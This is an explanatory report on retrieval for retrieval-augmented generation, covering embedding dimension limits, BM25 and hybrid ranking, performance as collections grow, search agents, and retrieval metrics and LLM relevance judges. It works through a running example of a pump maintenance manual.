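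| Retriever | Recall in the top 2 | Recall in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 85.7% | 93.6% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one embedding per token) | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| Promptriever | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| GritLM | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Gemini Embedding | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| E5-Mistral | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Snowflake Arctic | 0.4% | 3.3% |

The last six are dense retrievers with one embedding per document. GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector model. It keeps an embedding for every token, finds the best match in the document for each question token, and sums the similarities. BM25 can be seen as using one very long vector with a dimension for every word in the vocabulary, so a shortage of dimensions hardly affects it.

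These scores are very low for such simple questions, but the dimension limit probably does not explain them. In a smaller version of LIMIT with only the 46 relevant documents, freely placed vectors needed 12 dimensions to retrieve every pair. The best dense model had 4,096 dimensions, yet its recall in the top two results was only 54.3%.

Several replies support this reading. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites an older mathematical result that 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough for every top-*k* set, so five are enough for the pairs in LIMIT. Weller and colleagues acknowledge the result but note that it requires unlimited numerical precision, since the gaps between scores can be extremely small. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) answers that objection by proving that the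 dimension needed for the widest possible gaps grows roughly in proportion to *k* times the logarithm of the number of documents. Doubling the collection therefore adds only a small, fixed number of dimensions.

Wikum and colleagues instead looked for the fault in the question's embedding. For 20 datasets, they kept the document embeddings fixed and used the known answers to calculate the ideal embedding for each question. These ideal embeddings retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents on nearly all the datasets. The embeddings that real models produced rarely retrieved more than 50%, and often less than 25%. On LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B learned its training questions perfectly after further training, but its recall on new questions about the same 46 people was 6.8%. A multi-vector model reached 99.8%. The 95% figure is a generous upper limit on what a model could achieve, because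 embeddings chosen using the answers need not follow any rule that a model could learn. Wikum and colleagues also caution that a different training method might narrow the gap.

Single embeddings have a limit in principle. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) constructed families of questions and documents for which single embeddings must grow exponentially large, while multi-vector embeddings can stay manageable. But neither this result nor LIMIT shows how often ordinary technical questions run into the limit. The passages that answer a question about flange torque usually concern the same subject, whereas LIMIT pairs people at random. Its questions also repeat the exact words of the documents, and Weller and colleagues used BM25's failures to remove overlapping items from the data, which probably helped BM25. When they replaced the items in the small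 version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, which put it below most of the dense models. Qwen3 Embedding's score fell by 38.9%.

Some technical questions require unusual combinations of documents, such as the storage rules for one pump and the warranty terms for another. A badly split passage or a poorly placed question embedding would make a system keep finding only one of several required documents, and both are easier to fix than the geometric limit. VentureBeat's *New DeepMind study reveals a hidden bottleneck in vector search* quotes advice that this symptom clearly shows a system is hitting that limit, but the replies make that diagnosis doubtful.

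### Combining rankings and reranking

Since BM25 and embeddings miss different passages, a hybrid system runs both searches and merges the lists. It cannot simply add the scores, because BM25 has no fixed maximum and a cosine never exceeds 1. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each passage's position in the lists:

RRF(passage) = Σ 1 / (*c* + rank of the passage in list *i*), summed over the lists

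The constant *c*, usually 60, keeps a first place in one list from outweighing everything else. In the pump example, BM25 ranks the SK-4410 passage first and the SK-4401 passage second for the part-number question, and the embeddings reverse the order. Each passage scores 1/61 + 1/62, or 0.0325. Both stay near the top, but they tie because fusion uses only the ranks and ignores the scores, even though BM25 scored the right passage nearly thirteen times as high as the wrong one.

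A reranker can break the tie. The usual type, a cross-encoder, reads the question and one passage together, so it can compare "4410" with "4401" directly. Shah and colleagues describe this design as the upper bound for retrieval quality. On the small version of LIMIT, Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions at once, and it matched every question to the right pair of documents. But a cross-encoder must process every candidate again for each question, which is far too slow for a whole collection, so systems rerank only the best candidates from the first search. A reranker can also promote a passage that is on the right topic but lacks the answer.

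Singh (2026), an engineer at the tyre maker Goodyear, measured the gains in *TechRAG*, a system for searching several thousand papers on tyres and vehicle dynamics. Its index holds about 31,000 passages, and its keyword search keeps acronyms and codes intact. Experts labelled which passages were relevant to each of ten questions. In the table, precision is the share of the top five passages that are relevant.

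| Ranking method | Precision in the top 5 | Recall in the top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Embeddings alone | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Both, merged by reciprocal rank fusion | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Merged, then reranked | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Question rewriting and a keyword bonus added | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The test covered five passages for each of ten questions, so each gain of 0.08 means four more relevant passages out of 50. Singh calls the results preliminary. The embeddings came from MiniLM, one of the weaker models in Gajjar and Shah's test, and BM25 and the reranker might have improved the results less with a stronger embedding model.

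### Why TechRAG favours precision

Singh prioritizes precision over recall. A person can skip irrelevant search results, but a language model receives everything in the prompt, and Singh argues that weakly relevant, repetitive or contradictory passages can do disproportionate harm to the answer. TechRAG therefore retrieves many passages at first, then reranks them, removes duplicates and passes only the strongest to the model.

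Even the full system's recall was limited, as it left out 40% of the relevant passages on average. The precision and recall figures together imply roughly six or seven relevant passages per question, so a top five could not have held them all. This may not matter for a question with a single answer, but it could for the flange bolts if the missing passage says that the torque does not apply to stainless steel.

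Removing duplicates is also riskier in a collection of manuals than in a collection of research papers. TechRAG treats two passages as duplicates if their first 1,800 characters match, but its passages are about 3,500 characters long. Two revisions of a maintenance procedure might well share the same first 1,800 characters and differ only in a torque value near the end. The system would then discard one of them, possibly the current one.

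TechRAG has some protection against missing evidence. It scores the retrieved passages out of 100 and searches again with different terms if the score is below 50. But 40 points depend on the reranker's scores, and the rest are for specific data, varied sources, complete metadata and recent dates. Five excellent passages about flange torque could therefore score highly even if none included the exception for stainless steel. Before writing the answer, the system also uses a model to check for gaps in the evidence, but that model receives only the question and the retrieved material. If none of that material mentions stainless steel, the model is unlikely to detect the missing exception.

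## What happens as the collection grows

TechRAG's index holds about 31,000 passages and the Cessna system searches a single manual, but many organisations hold hundreds of thousands of documents. A retriever that did well on a small index often does worse as the collection grows, even if the questions and the documents that answer them stay the same.

### Why extra documents push out the right one

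The number of candidate passages grows while k stays fixed. Suppose the pump firm adds manuals for other models, and one in every 10,000 new passages scores higher than the right torque table for the technician's question. After 10,000 new passages, about one outranks the table, which still reaches the top five. After 100,000, about ten outrank it, and the language model will rarely receive it. The rate differs between questions. A question that names part SK-4410 may have few near matches in a collection of any size, so the average score across questions falls gradually.

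In dense retrieval, new passages do not change the table's similarity to the question, so its rank can only stay the same or fall. BM25 is less predictable because new documents change how rare each word is, which can reorder the old passages. For example, adding the firm's holiday policies makes "torque" rarer, so it counts for more, while adding manuals full of torque tables makes it count for less.

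Company records seem to contain many near matches. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) presents a test collection of about 500,000 documents from an invented software company, Redwood Inference, and measures how similar a document's embedding is to those of its ten nearest neighbours. The average cosine similarity was 0.83, the same as in real records from Onyx, the company behind the benchmark. In a collection of web pages it was 0.69. Size may explain part of the gap, since the web collection is a fifth as large and documents in larger collections tend to have closer neighbours.

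Experiments on collection size can mislead unless they separate two kinds of growth. New documents may be background, which cannot answer the questions, or they may contain answers that the collection lacked. *M-RAG* (2026) tested background alone by keeping the document with the answer in the index and adding others from the same benchmark. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, a system using dense retrieval over fixed-size passages was scored from 0 to 1 on word overlap with the reference answers. Its score fell 45%, from 0.131 with only the right document in the index to 0.072 with the full collection. The paper's own method, which searches short summaries of meaning instead of whole passages, lost 11%. Both systems scored poorly even with a single document, so better systems may not show losses of the same size.

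### One company's records at 28 sizes

*BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of background growth. It uses the 500 questions from *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, which range from simple lookups to questions that need every relevant document or have no answer in the collection. The smallest version of the collection has 1,144 documents:

- 722 documents that the benchmark lists as evidence for at least one question
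- 326 "traps", which cover the same subject as an evidence document but give the wrong version, date or decision
- 99 "lures", which resemble answers to the unanswerable questions
- two overviews of the company, less five duplicates across these groups

Wang and colleagues then added the remaining documents in a fixed order, making each version about a quarter larger than the last. The 28th version has 511,959 documents and 601 million tokens. Each version contains all the smaller ones, so the questions, evidence and traps never change.

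The same model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote all the answers. For BM25 and dense retrieval, it received the top five passages, each up to 1,200 tokens long. In a third system, the model worked as an agent that could list folders, search for an exact string and read documents, with a limit of 80 model calls per question. A judge model gave zero to any answer that disagreed with the reference answer and scored the others by the share of required facts they contained. The table shows average scores out of 100.

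| Documents | Tokens | BM25 | File-search agent | Dense retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 1.7 million | 74.7 | 77.4 | 58.1 |
| 2,254 | 3.0 million | 71.4 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| 6,980 | 8.5 million | 70.1 | 69.9 | 51.0 |
| 21,614 | 25.6 million | 64.9 | 62.6 | 44.2 |
| 131,876 | 154.7 million | 55.2 | 50.9 | 36.0 |
| 511,959 | 600.8 million | 50.5 | 30.7 | 29.9 |

All three systems got worse as the collection grew. BM25 kept about two thirds of its initial score, dense retrieval half and the file-search agent 40%. Wang and colleagues estimate that BM25 overtakes the agent at roughly 10 million tokens, but that figure is rounded, and the two systems score almost the same on either side of it. At 131,876 documents, BM25's lead was still under five points. The gap became large only between that size and the largest one tested, when the agent lost 20 points. The team did not test the agent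 at any size in between, so it is unclear where the steep fall begins.

The fall is probably due in large part to the agent's search tool, which returns at most 30 file paths, unranked. That may be enough to include every match for a project name among 1,144 documents, but the same name may match thousands of files among half a million. On a sample of 150 questions at full size, the agent found at least one evidence document for 39.0%, compared with 71.6% for BM25. On the questions where it found one, the agent averaged 85.9, compared with 73.8 for BM25 on the questions where BM25 found one.

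Wang and colleagues confirmed this by giving the agent BM25 as its search tool. On the same 150 questions, with the collection at full size, the agent scored 69.4 with BM25 and 36.9 with file search, while BM25 without an agent scored 54.8. Ranking the whole collection led the agent to the right documents, and further searches then improved on the first five passages.

Searching files also used far more tokens than retrieval. At the smallest collection size, the agent used 226,000 tokens per question, 39 times as many as BM25's 5,800, while dense retrieval used 4,900. Token use barely changed with collection size for BM25 and dense retrieval, but the agent's had risen to 343,000 by 21,614 documents. On the 150-question sample at full size, the agent used 895,000 tokens per question, including retries. The agent with BM25 used 101,000.

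The averages don't show the agent's strength on questions that require every relevant document. With 42,587 documents in the collection, it scored 56 on these questions, while BM25 scored 27. Five passages are too few to answer a question such as "Which of our pumps does this recall affect?"

Graph-based systems, which use a language model to extract entities and relations from every passage, were limited instead by the number of tokens needed to build their indexes. The best of them, HippoRAG 2, used 724 million tokens to index 131,876 documents and scored 41.0, about 14 points below BM25. Wang and colleagues estimate that another, LightRAG, would need about 102 billion tokens to index the full collection, which would take four years on a single installation.

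### How far the result carries

Redwood Inference's records differ from a library of manuals in that a language model wrote them and more than three quarters are Slack messages and emails. Their subjects also overlap more than those of real records. Documents from different topic clusters had an average cosine similarity of 0.50, compared with 0.36 at Onyx. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* attributes this to the model's difficulty inventing realistic off-topic material, and says the benchmark therefore behaves like a larger collection than its document count suggests. A real company with half a million documents might see a smaller decline.

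The dense retriever used an embedding model with only 600 million parameters, the smallest in its family. A larger one might have come closer to BM25. The 80-call limit also hurt the agent, which ran out of calls on 31% of questions on the full collection. But its score also fell on questions it finished within the limit, so a higher limit would not have prevented the whole drop.

The wording of the questions probably favoured BM25. Wang and colleagues note that company questions contain exact names and terms, while the traps are close in meaning but wrong in fact. When they reworded about 150 questions, the file-search agent led BM25 by 9.4 points at 1,144 documents and 7.1 at 2,254, compared with 2.7 and 4.0 on the full question set with the original wording. BM25 still beat dense retrieval on the reworded questions. They tested rewording only at these two small sizes, so the crossover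 could come much later for users who do not know the company's terms.

### When more documents improve the answers

In *Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025), enlarging the collection improved the answers. The team divided about 264 million web pages into 12 parts of 22 million and added them to the index one at a time. A dense retriever found the top ten pages, and a reranker chose eight passages from them. Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters then answered three sets of general-knowledge questions.

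With the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of Natural Questions answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 28.5% with one part of the collection to 34.3% with three and 34.9% with all 12. With two parts, this model scored 32.3%, compared with 30.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model with one part. Enlarging the collection could therefore improve accuracy as much as doubling the size of the model. Beyond about five parts, the gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

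Ning and colleagues traced the improvement to the eight passages, which more often included the text of the correct answer as the collection grew. The models' success at using such passages stayed roughly constant. For example, one question was which soft drink used the slogan "Obey your thirst". Many web pages mention that it was Sprite, so each new part of the collection gave the retriever more chances to find one. Counting passages that contain the answer text can overstate how many are useful, because a passage can contain the word "Sprite" without mentioning the slogan.

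These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, whose smallest collection already held all the evidence, so they could add only background. The pump firm's situation is closer to Wang's. If the revision 4 manual is missing, adding it makes a correct answer possible. But once it is there, 500 manuals for other pumps add no more copies of model B's torque, only more tables that resemble the one containing it. Ning and colleagues warn against applying their results to company collections, partly because their models had probably seen much of the web in training. Where a collection cannot grow freely, they recommend adding documents likely to contain needed answers rather than more low-value text.

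The firm cannot leave out the other manuals because other technicians need them. But it can filter by pump model before searching, as it would by revision, so that passages from the other manuals do not displace those from model B's in the results.

### Searching more than once

An agent can also recover from a poor first search. If a search for "pump leaking" finds nothing useful, it can try "liquid escapes". If it finds the torque table in clause 7.2 and the words "For lubricated threads, see clause 7.3", it can look up clause 7.3. A single-pass system has to find both clauses with the technician's original question.

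*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this helps. It takes 830 questions from BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark whose questions describe an obscure person or thing through several indirect clues. Because the live web changes, it uses a fixed collection of 100,195 web pages. Fourteen student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking that the collection contained the evidence for every question, which averaged 6.1 pages per question. Most of the other pages came from searching the web for parts of the questions, so many cover related subjects.

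When given the full question as a single search, even the best retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, placed only 14.5% of the evidence pages in its top five results. GPT-5 searched about 22 times per question with the same retriever, seeing the start of five pages each time. It found 79.0% of the evidence and answered 70.1% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 saw at most about 110 pages per question, while the top 100 results from the single search held 47.7% of the evidence, so changing the search terms helped more than reading further down one list would have.

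A better retriever still improved accuracy. With BM25, GPT-5 searched slightly more often but answered only 55.9% of questions correctly. GPT-4.1, which searched less, answered 35.4% correctly with the dense retriever and 14.6% with BM25. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence pages directly, it answered 93.5% correctly, so most of its errors came from failing to find the evidence.

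BM25 did much worse than dense retrieval on this benchmark, the reverse of the result with Redwood Inference's records. BrowseComp questions leave out the names that BM25 relies on, and the best embedding model in this test was larger, with 8 billion parameters. But the 600-million-parameter version, which Wang and colleagues also used, still beat BM25, though it put only 6.2% of the evidence in the top five, compared with BM25's 1.2%. Model size alone therefore can't explain the reversal, and the wording of the questions probably matters more. A technician who asks about "model B" and "revision 4" is using the kind of exact terms on which BM25 did well.

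Chen and colleagues then added general web pages, bringing the collection to 9,771,311 documents. By their own counts, this is about 97.5 times the original size, though they describe it as roughly ten times. They tested answers with two models, Qwen3-32B and SearchR1-32B. The table shows the Qwen3-32B results.

| Measure | 100,195 documents | 9,771,311 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the top 100, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 47.7% | 37.6% |
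| Evidence in the top 100, BM25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Correct answers with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| Correct answers with BM25 | 3.5% | 5.4% |

Dense retrieval got worse, as expected, but BM25 improved. Chen and colleagues think the larger collection gave BM25 better estimates of how rare each word is. The original pages came from searches about the questions, so words that matter to the questions may have been unusually common among them. Adding general web pages would make those words rarer. A firm that adds more pump manuals is unlikely to see the same benefit.

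The dense retriever lost only about a fifth of its recall when the collection grew nearly a hundredfold, probably because most of the new pages had little to do with the questions and so did not rank highly. The test also provides little evidence about agents, because Qwen3-32B searched only about once per question and SearchR1-32B less than twice.

### Newer agents on larger collections

Stronger agents have since raised scores on both versions of the benchmark. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached 91.2% on the original, which uses the open web. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp-Plus with two search methods. The model answered 69.0% of the 830 questions correctly with the dense retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and 80.0% with file-search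 commands alone, at about 30% lower cost. The file-search agent correctly answered 176 questions that the other missed. For 142 of these, the dense retriever had returned at least one page containing the answer, so the advantage came largely from closer reading.

That advantage did not last as the collection grew. On a sample of 100 questions, doubling the collection to 200,000 documents lowered the file-search agent's accuracy by 13.6 points and raised its average number of tool calls from 38.5 to 86.9. At 400,000 documents, it answered 37.5% correctly and hit its tool-call limit on 20 questions. A stronger model therefore had the same trouble as Qwen3.6-27B finding a first useful document.

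Three other teams combined ranking with file search. In *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (Zhuang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), each search copies up to 1,000 documents ranked by BM25 into a working folder, and the agent searches for strings only there. *DR-DCI* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar folder that the agent can enlarge as it learns more. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) ranks documents by their embeddings, searches them for strings in that order and reranks the matches. All three teams tested versions of GPT-5.4 on samples of 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions and added general web pages to the original 100,000 documents.

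| System | Model | Source | Original collection | Enlarged collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File search alone | nano | Zhuang and colleagues | 71% | 60% (1 million) |
| BM25 working folder | nano | Zhuang and colleagues | 64% | 65% (1 million) |
| BM25 working folder | mini | Zhuang and colleagues | 77% | 81% (1 million) |
| BM25 working folder | mini | *A New Role for Relevance* | 77% | 69% (1 million) |
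| Ranked file search | mini | *A New Role for Relevance* | 84% | 79% (1 million) |
| Expandable working folder | nano | Lu and colleagues | 80% | 70% (10 million) |

Ranking documents before searching them helps on large collections. At 10 million documents, Lu and colleagues found file search alone too slow to test, but their own system, which ranks first, lost only ten points. Its working folder held about 1,000 to 1,400 documents at every collection size.

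Two teams added pages to the collection and tested the same BM25 system with the same model, but one found a gain of four points and the other a loss of eight. *A New Role for Relevance* attributes the loss to the length of the added web pages, since long pages are more likely to contain a search string by accident. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that their gain came from better estimates of word rarity, or from unlabelled added pages that contained evidence. Neither team tested its explanation by varying the added pages. Zhuang and colleagues caution that differences of a few points on 100 questions are only rough indications.

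The second team's data also show how an agent can miss evidence that the ranking has found. When the collection grew to a million documents, the ranked list of up to 10,000 files still contained nearly all the evidence. But string searches within that list found far fewer of the evidence files than in smaller collections, because accidental matches filled the results. In a collection of pump documents, for example, a search for a torque of "85" would also match page numbers, part numbers and pressures. The agent may then conclude that there is no more evidence to find.

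Agents can also go wrong after finding the right documents. On the full 830 questions, Lu and colleagues identified 49 cases in which their agent reported low confidence and said it lacked an answer or evidence. They kept the documents it had collected, discarded its reasoning and restarted the agent. Overall accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.3%, so in some cases the agent's earlier reasoning had kept it from using evidence it already had. Wang and colleagues found that an agent using file search sometimes made the opposite mistake, giving an unsupported answer where a single-pass system would have abstained.

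Ranking first also saves time. In Lu and colleagues' test on the original collection, file search alone took an average of 52 minutes per question, too long for a technician standing beside a pump, while their system took about two and a half minutes.

GPT-5.4 with ranked file search had the highest score on BrowseComp-Plus in these tests, at 91%. *A New Role for Relevance* tested that combination only on the original 100,000 documents, and Zhuang and colleagues also left the full GPT-5.4 out of their million-document test. A stronger agent may recover better from a bad search, but the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest it will still need a ranked index to find its first useful document.

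## How retrieval precision is measured

The tests so far scored retrievers in different ways. Gajjar and Shah counted how often the right passage came first, El Bachyr and colleagues averaged reciprocal ranks, and Singh reported precision and recall. These metrics are all simple to compute from a ranked list of passages and labels marking which passages are relevant, and most of the difficulty is in the labels.

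### The standard metrics

In these formulas, relᵢ is 1 if the passage at rank *i* is relevant and 0 otherwise. *R* is the number of relevant passages in the whole collection.

- Precision at *k* = (rel₁ + … + relₖ) / *k*
- Recall at *k* = (rel₁ + … + relₖ) / *R*
- Reciprocal rank = 1 / (rank of the first relevant passage)
- nDCG at *k* = DCG / (DCG of the best possible list), where DCG = Σ relᵢ / log₂(*i* + 1), for *i* = 1 to *k*

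nDCG stands for normalised discounted cumulative gain. Its logarithmic discount gives less credit to passages lower in the ranking, so a relevant passage counts 1 at rank 1, 0.5 at rank 3 and 0.39 at rank 5.

Suppose four passages in the pump collection bear on the technician's question about flange bolts. They are the tightening order, clause 7.3 on lubricated threads, the instructions for the torque wrench, and the torque table itself. Two retrievers return these lists, with the relevant passages in bold:

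| Rank | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Tightening order** | **Tightening order** |
| 2 | Storage of spare bolts | **Lubricated threads** |
| 3 | **Lubricated threads** | **Torque wrench** |
| 4 | Warranty terms | Storage of spare bolts |
| 5 | **Torque table** | Warranty terms |

Both lists have a precision of 3/5 (0.6), a recall of 3/4 (0.75) and a reciprocal rank of 1. Only their nDCG differs. The best possible list would start with all four relevant passages and have a DCG of 2.562.

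- List A: (1 + 0.5 + 0.387) / 2.562 = 0.74
- List B: (1 + 0.631 + 0.5) / 2.562 = 0.83

List B has the better score, but only list A contains the torque value, so a model can't answer the question from list B.

Graded labels help somewhat. If the judges give the torque table a 2 and the other three relevant passages a 1, list A scores 0.64 and list B 0.60. The order is now right, but list B still scores 0.60 without containing the answer. These metrics also don't penalize passages that are likely to mislead the model, which newer metrics such as UDCG are designed to do.

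Precision also depends on how many relevant passages exist for each question, which matters for specialist collections. If only one passage in the collection is relevant, even a perfect retriever has a precision at 5 of 0.2. A low average may therefore reflect questions with few relevant passages rather than a poor retriever, so precision figures from different collections are hard to compare.

### Context precision

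Many evaluation tools report a metric called "context precision", but they calculate it differently. Ragas' *Context Precision*, a page from the documentation of a popular open-source tool, gives this formula:

Context precision = Σ (precision at *i* × relᵢ) / (number of relevant passages in the top *k*), for *i* = 1 to *k*

*Context Precision*, from the monitoring software company Splunk, gives each passage a weight of 1/*i* and divides the total weight of the relevant passages by the total weight of all retrieved passages. *RAGCHECKER* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the unweighted share of retrieved passages that are relevant. The table applies all three formulas to the pump lists and to list C, which has one relevant passage at the top and four irrelevant ones below it.

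| Formula | List A | List B | List C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Splunk | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Ru and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

If an operator switched tools, the context precision of list C could fall from 1.00 to 0.20 without any change to the retriever. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ragR* that the Ragas formula ignores everything ranked below the last useful passage, so it does not measure how much irrelevant text the model receives. Ragas also offers a version based on passage identifiers, which is plain precision. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes context precision as a measure of the model's output, but the Ragas page it refers to describes a measure of the retriever.

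The tools also define relevance differently. Ru and colleagues break the reference answer into separate claims and count a passage as relevant if it supports at least one of them. If the reference answer is "85 N·m", only the torque table qualifies, so list A scores 0.20 and list B scores 0. They also measure claim recall, the share of the reference answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. Here it would be 1 for list A, which contains the torque value the technician needs, and 0 for list B, which doesn't.

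Ragas normally uses a language model to judge whether each passage was useful for reaching the reference answer. When no reference answer exists, it can compare the passages with the system's own answer instead. This is risky because a passage can count as useful even when it led to a wrong answer. If the system takes "65 N·m" from the revision 3 table, the retriever gets a high score even though it found the wrong edition.

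### Expert labels and unjudged passages

No expert can read every passage in a large collection for every test question. Test designers therefore use pooling, in which several retrievers each contribute their top-ranked results and people judge only those results. TREC, a long-running series of retrieval tests organised by the US standards agency NIST, uses this method. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, reports that judging for one TREC task usually takes six contractors two to four weeks.

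Evaluation software usually treats passages outside the pool as irrelevant. If the pool for the flange question had missed the torque table, only three passages would count as relevant. List A's precision would drop to 0.4 and its recall to 0.67, while list B's precision would stay at 0.6 and its recall would rise to 1. List A would score lower even though it contains the answer, because no earlier retriever had found the torque table.

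Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues (2026), in *NormasTCU*, used pooling to build a legal test collection from 14,469 rules and other normative acts of Brazil's federal audit court. For each of 46 searches, they gathered 20 documents, mostly from three retrievers of the same design that differed only in the text they indexed. Four of the court's auditors, who knew the collection well, graded the documents as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. After private documents were removed, 812 search-document pairs remained, about 0.1% of all possible pairs.

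The auditors could add relevant documents that the pool had missed, but they added only seven. Fernandes and colleagues take this as a sign that the pool was nearly complete, but it is weak evidence because someone grading a list of 20 documents has little reason to look for more. The best of the 15 retrievers the team then tested had a precision at 10 of only 0.19. With about 6.5 relevant documents per search, a perfect retriever could have reached roughly 0.65. Some of the shortfall may come from relevant documents that nobody judged.

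Experts also disagree about what is relevant. The auditors grading a search-document pair all gave the same grade for 54% of pairs, but for 18%, at least one called the document irrelevant while another called it relevant. Fernandes and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to reasonable differences of interpretation. For example, one search was "rules of procedure", and both the court and its training institute have such rules, each with several amendments. An auditor might count every amendment as relevant, or only the court's main text.

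Some relevance labels are unfair to retrievers because they depend on connections that no retriever could make from the text alone. Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Averages*, examined NFCorpus, a widely used medical test collection. For the search "Arkansas", its labels mark documents about research conducted in that state as relevant, although those documents never mention it.

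### Language models as judges

Language models can label passages far more cheaply than experts. Researchers usually measure how well the two agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In February 2026, Fernandes and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 grade the same 812 pairs as the auditors. They used a version of kappa that penalises large differences in grade more than small ones. Kappa between a model and an auditor ranged from 0.32 to 0.53, compared with 0.55 to 0.73 between two auditors.

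The models labelled too many documents relevant. The auditors' average grades put 63% of the documents in the irrelevant category, but GPT-5 mini put only about 26% there. Of the documents that the auditors unanimously judged irrelevant, GPT-5 mini labelled just over half irrelevant, and DeepSeek-V3.2 about three quarters. Labels like these make a retriever's precision look higher than it would with expert labels.

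Agreement was higher in a test by Rehman and colleagues, which included an anatomy textbook. GPT-4o mini and two people judged whether each of 150 retrieved passages was useful for answering a question. Kappa averaged 0.66 between the model and each person, and was 0.93 between the two people. Results were similar for a policy brief and for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The people had a written protocol and a reference answer for each question, so they had less to interpret than the auditors, who received only a short search phrase. *Expanding Relevance Judgments for Medical Case-based Retrieval Task with Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports an agreement score of 0.6 between its best set-up and manual judgments.

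In *Cultural Analytics for Good* (2026), GPT-5 mini graded documents from a collection of 19th-century British writing, and experts who checked 40% of the grades agreed with nearly all of them. The same model often disagreed with the Brazilian auditors. The British material may have been easier to grade, but the procedure also differed, because these experts were checking existing grades. Fernandes and colleagues describe an earlier legal collection in which an expert reviewed a model's labels and agreed with all of them. The collection's creators warned that people tend to accept a label they are reviewing unless it is obviously wrong.

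Smaller models have more basic weaknesses as judges. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on web passages that TREC assessors had already graded. On a yes-or-no label, the models overrated 19% to 45% of passages and underrated far fewer. They also tended to give a passage a lower grade when it was shortened without changing its meaning.

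### Can model judges replace people?

Many researchers care more about which retriever performs best than about individual labels, and model judges are more reliable for that purpose. Researchers compare two rankings of retrievers with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and falls by 0.1 for every 5% of pairs that they order differently. When the 15 retrievers were ranked using the models' labels and the auditors' combined labels, tau between the rankings was 0.81 to 0.92 for nDCG, 0.79 to 0.87 for precision at 10, and 0.77 to 0.85 for recall at 10. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that model labels can support comparisons by nDCG or reciprocal rank but not by precision or recall. Their study used only 46 searches, and eight of the 15 retrievers were variants of BM25, so this conclusion may not hold elsewhere.

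In the same experiment, two of the four auditors each produced an nDCG ranking with a tau of only 0.54 against the combined ranking, lower than any of the models. Those two had each skipped around 90 to 100 pairs, which explains some of the gap. Even so, an organisation that can afford only one expert may get a steadier ranking from a model.

Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) concluded that labels from Umbrela, a tool that has a language model grade passages, could replace human labels in TREC. Across 75 systems, the two sets of labels produced rankings with a tau of 0.89. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) reply that weak systems inflate this figure because they are easy to tell apart. Among the top 20 systems, where researchers look for progress, tau was 0.51. However, only 27 searches had human labels, so some of the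 disagreement about the top systems may be noise.

*Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) gives another reason not to rely on such correlations. Very poor labels can still produce a respectable ranking of systems. A baseline that treated passages as irrelevant agreed with human labels less than chance would predict, but its ranking of systems by precision or recall at 50 had a correlation of 0.70 with the human ranking.

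Clarke and Dietz mainly object that using a model to grade passages for relevance is circular. The model does the same job as a reranker, so a developer can put the judge inside the system under test. One team did this deliberately at TREC 2024, using GPT-4o to grade and order the results of its own retrievers. Its entry ranked fifth by Umbrela's labels and 28th by human labels.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team reranked its results with Umbrela. Twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95, close to perfect, by Umbrela's own labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 by human labels. The reranking did improve results by human standards, so Umbrela's judgments were useful for ranking, but they could no longer measure how good the ranking was. A firm that uses the same model as reranker and judge has the same problem, even if nobody intends to cheat.

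Soboroff objects that the judge also limits how well a retriever can score. If a retriever finds a relevant passage that the judge fails to recognise as relevant, the test counts it as an error, so the test cannot show that a retriever is better than the judge. This matters most in specialist fields, where a judge may miss the significance of a clause number or a defined term.

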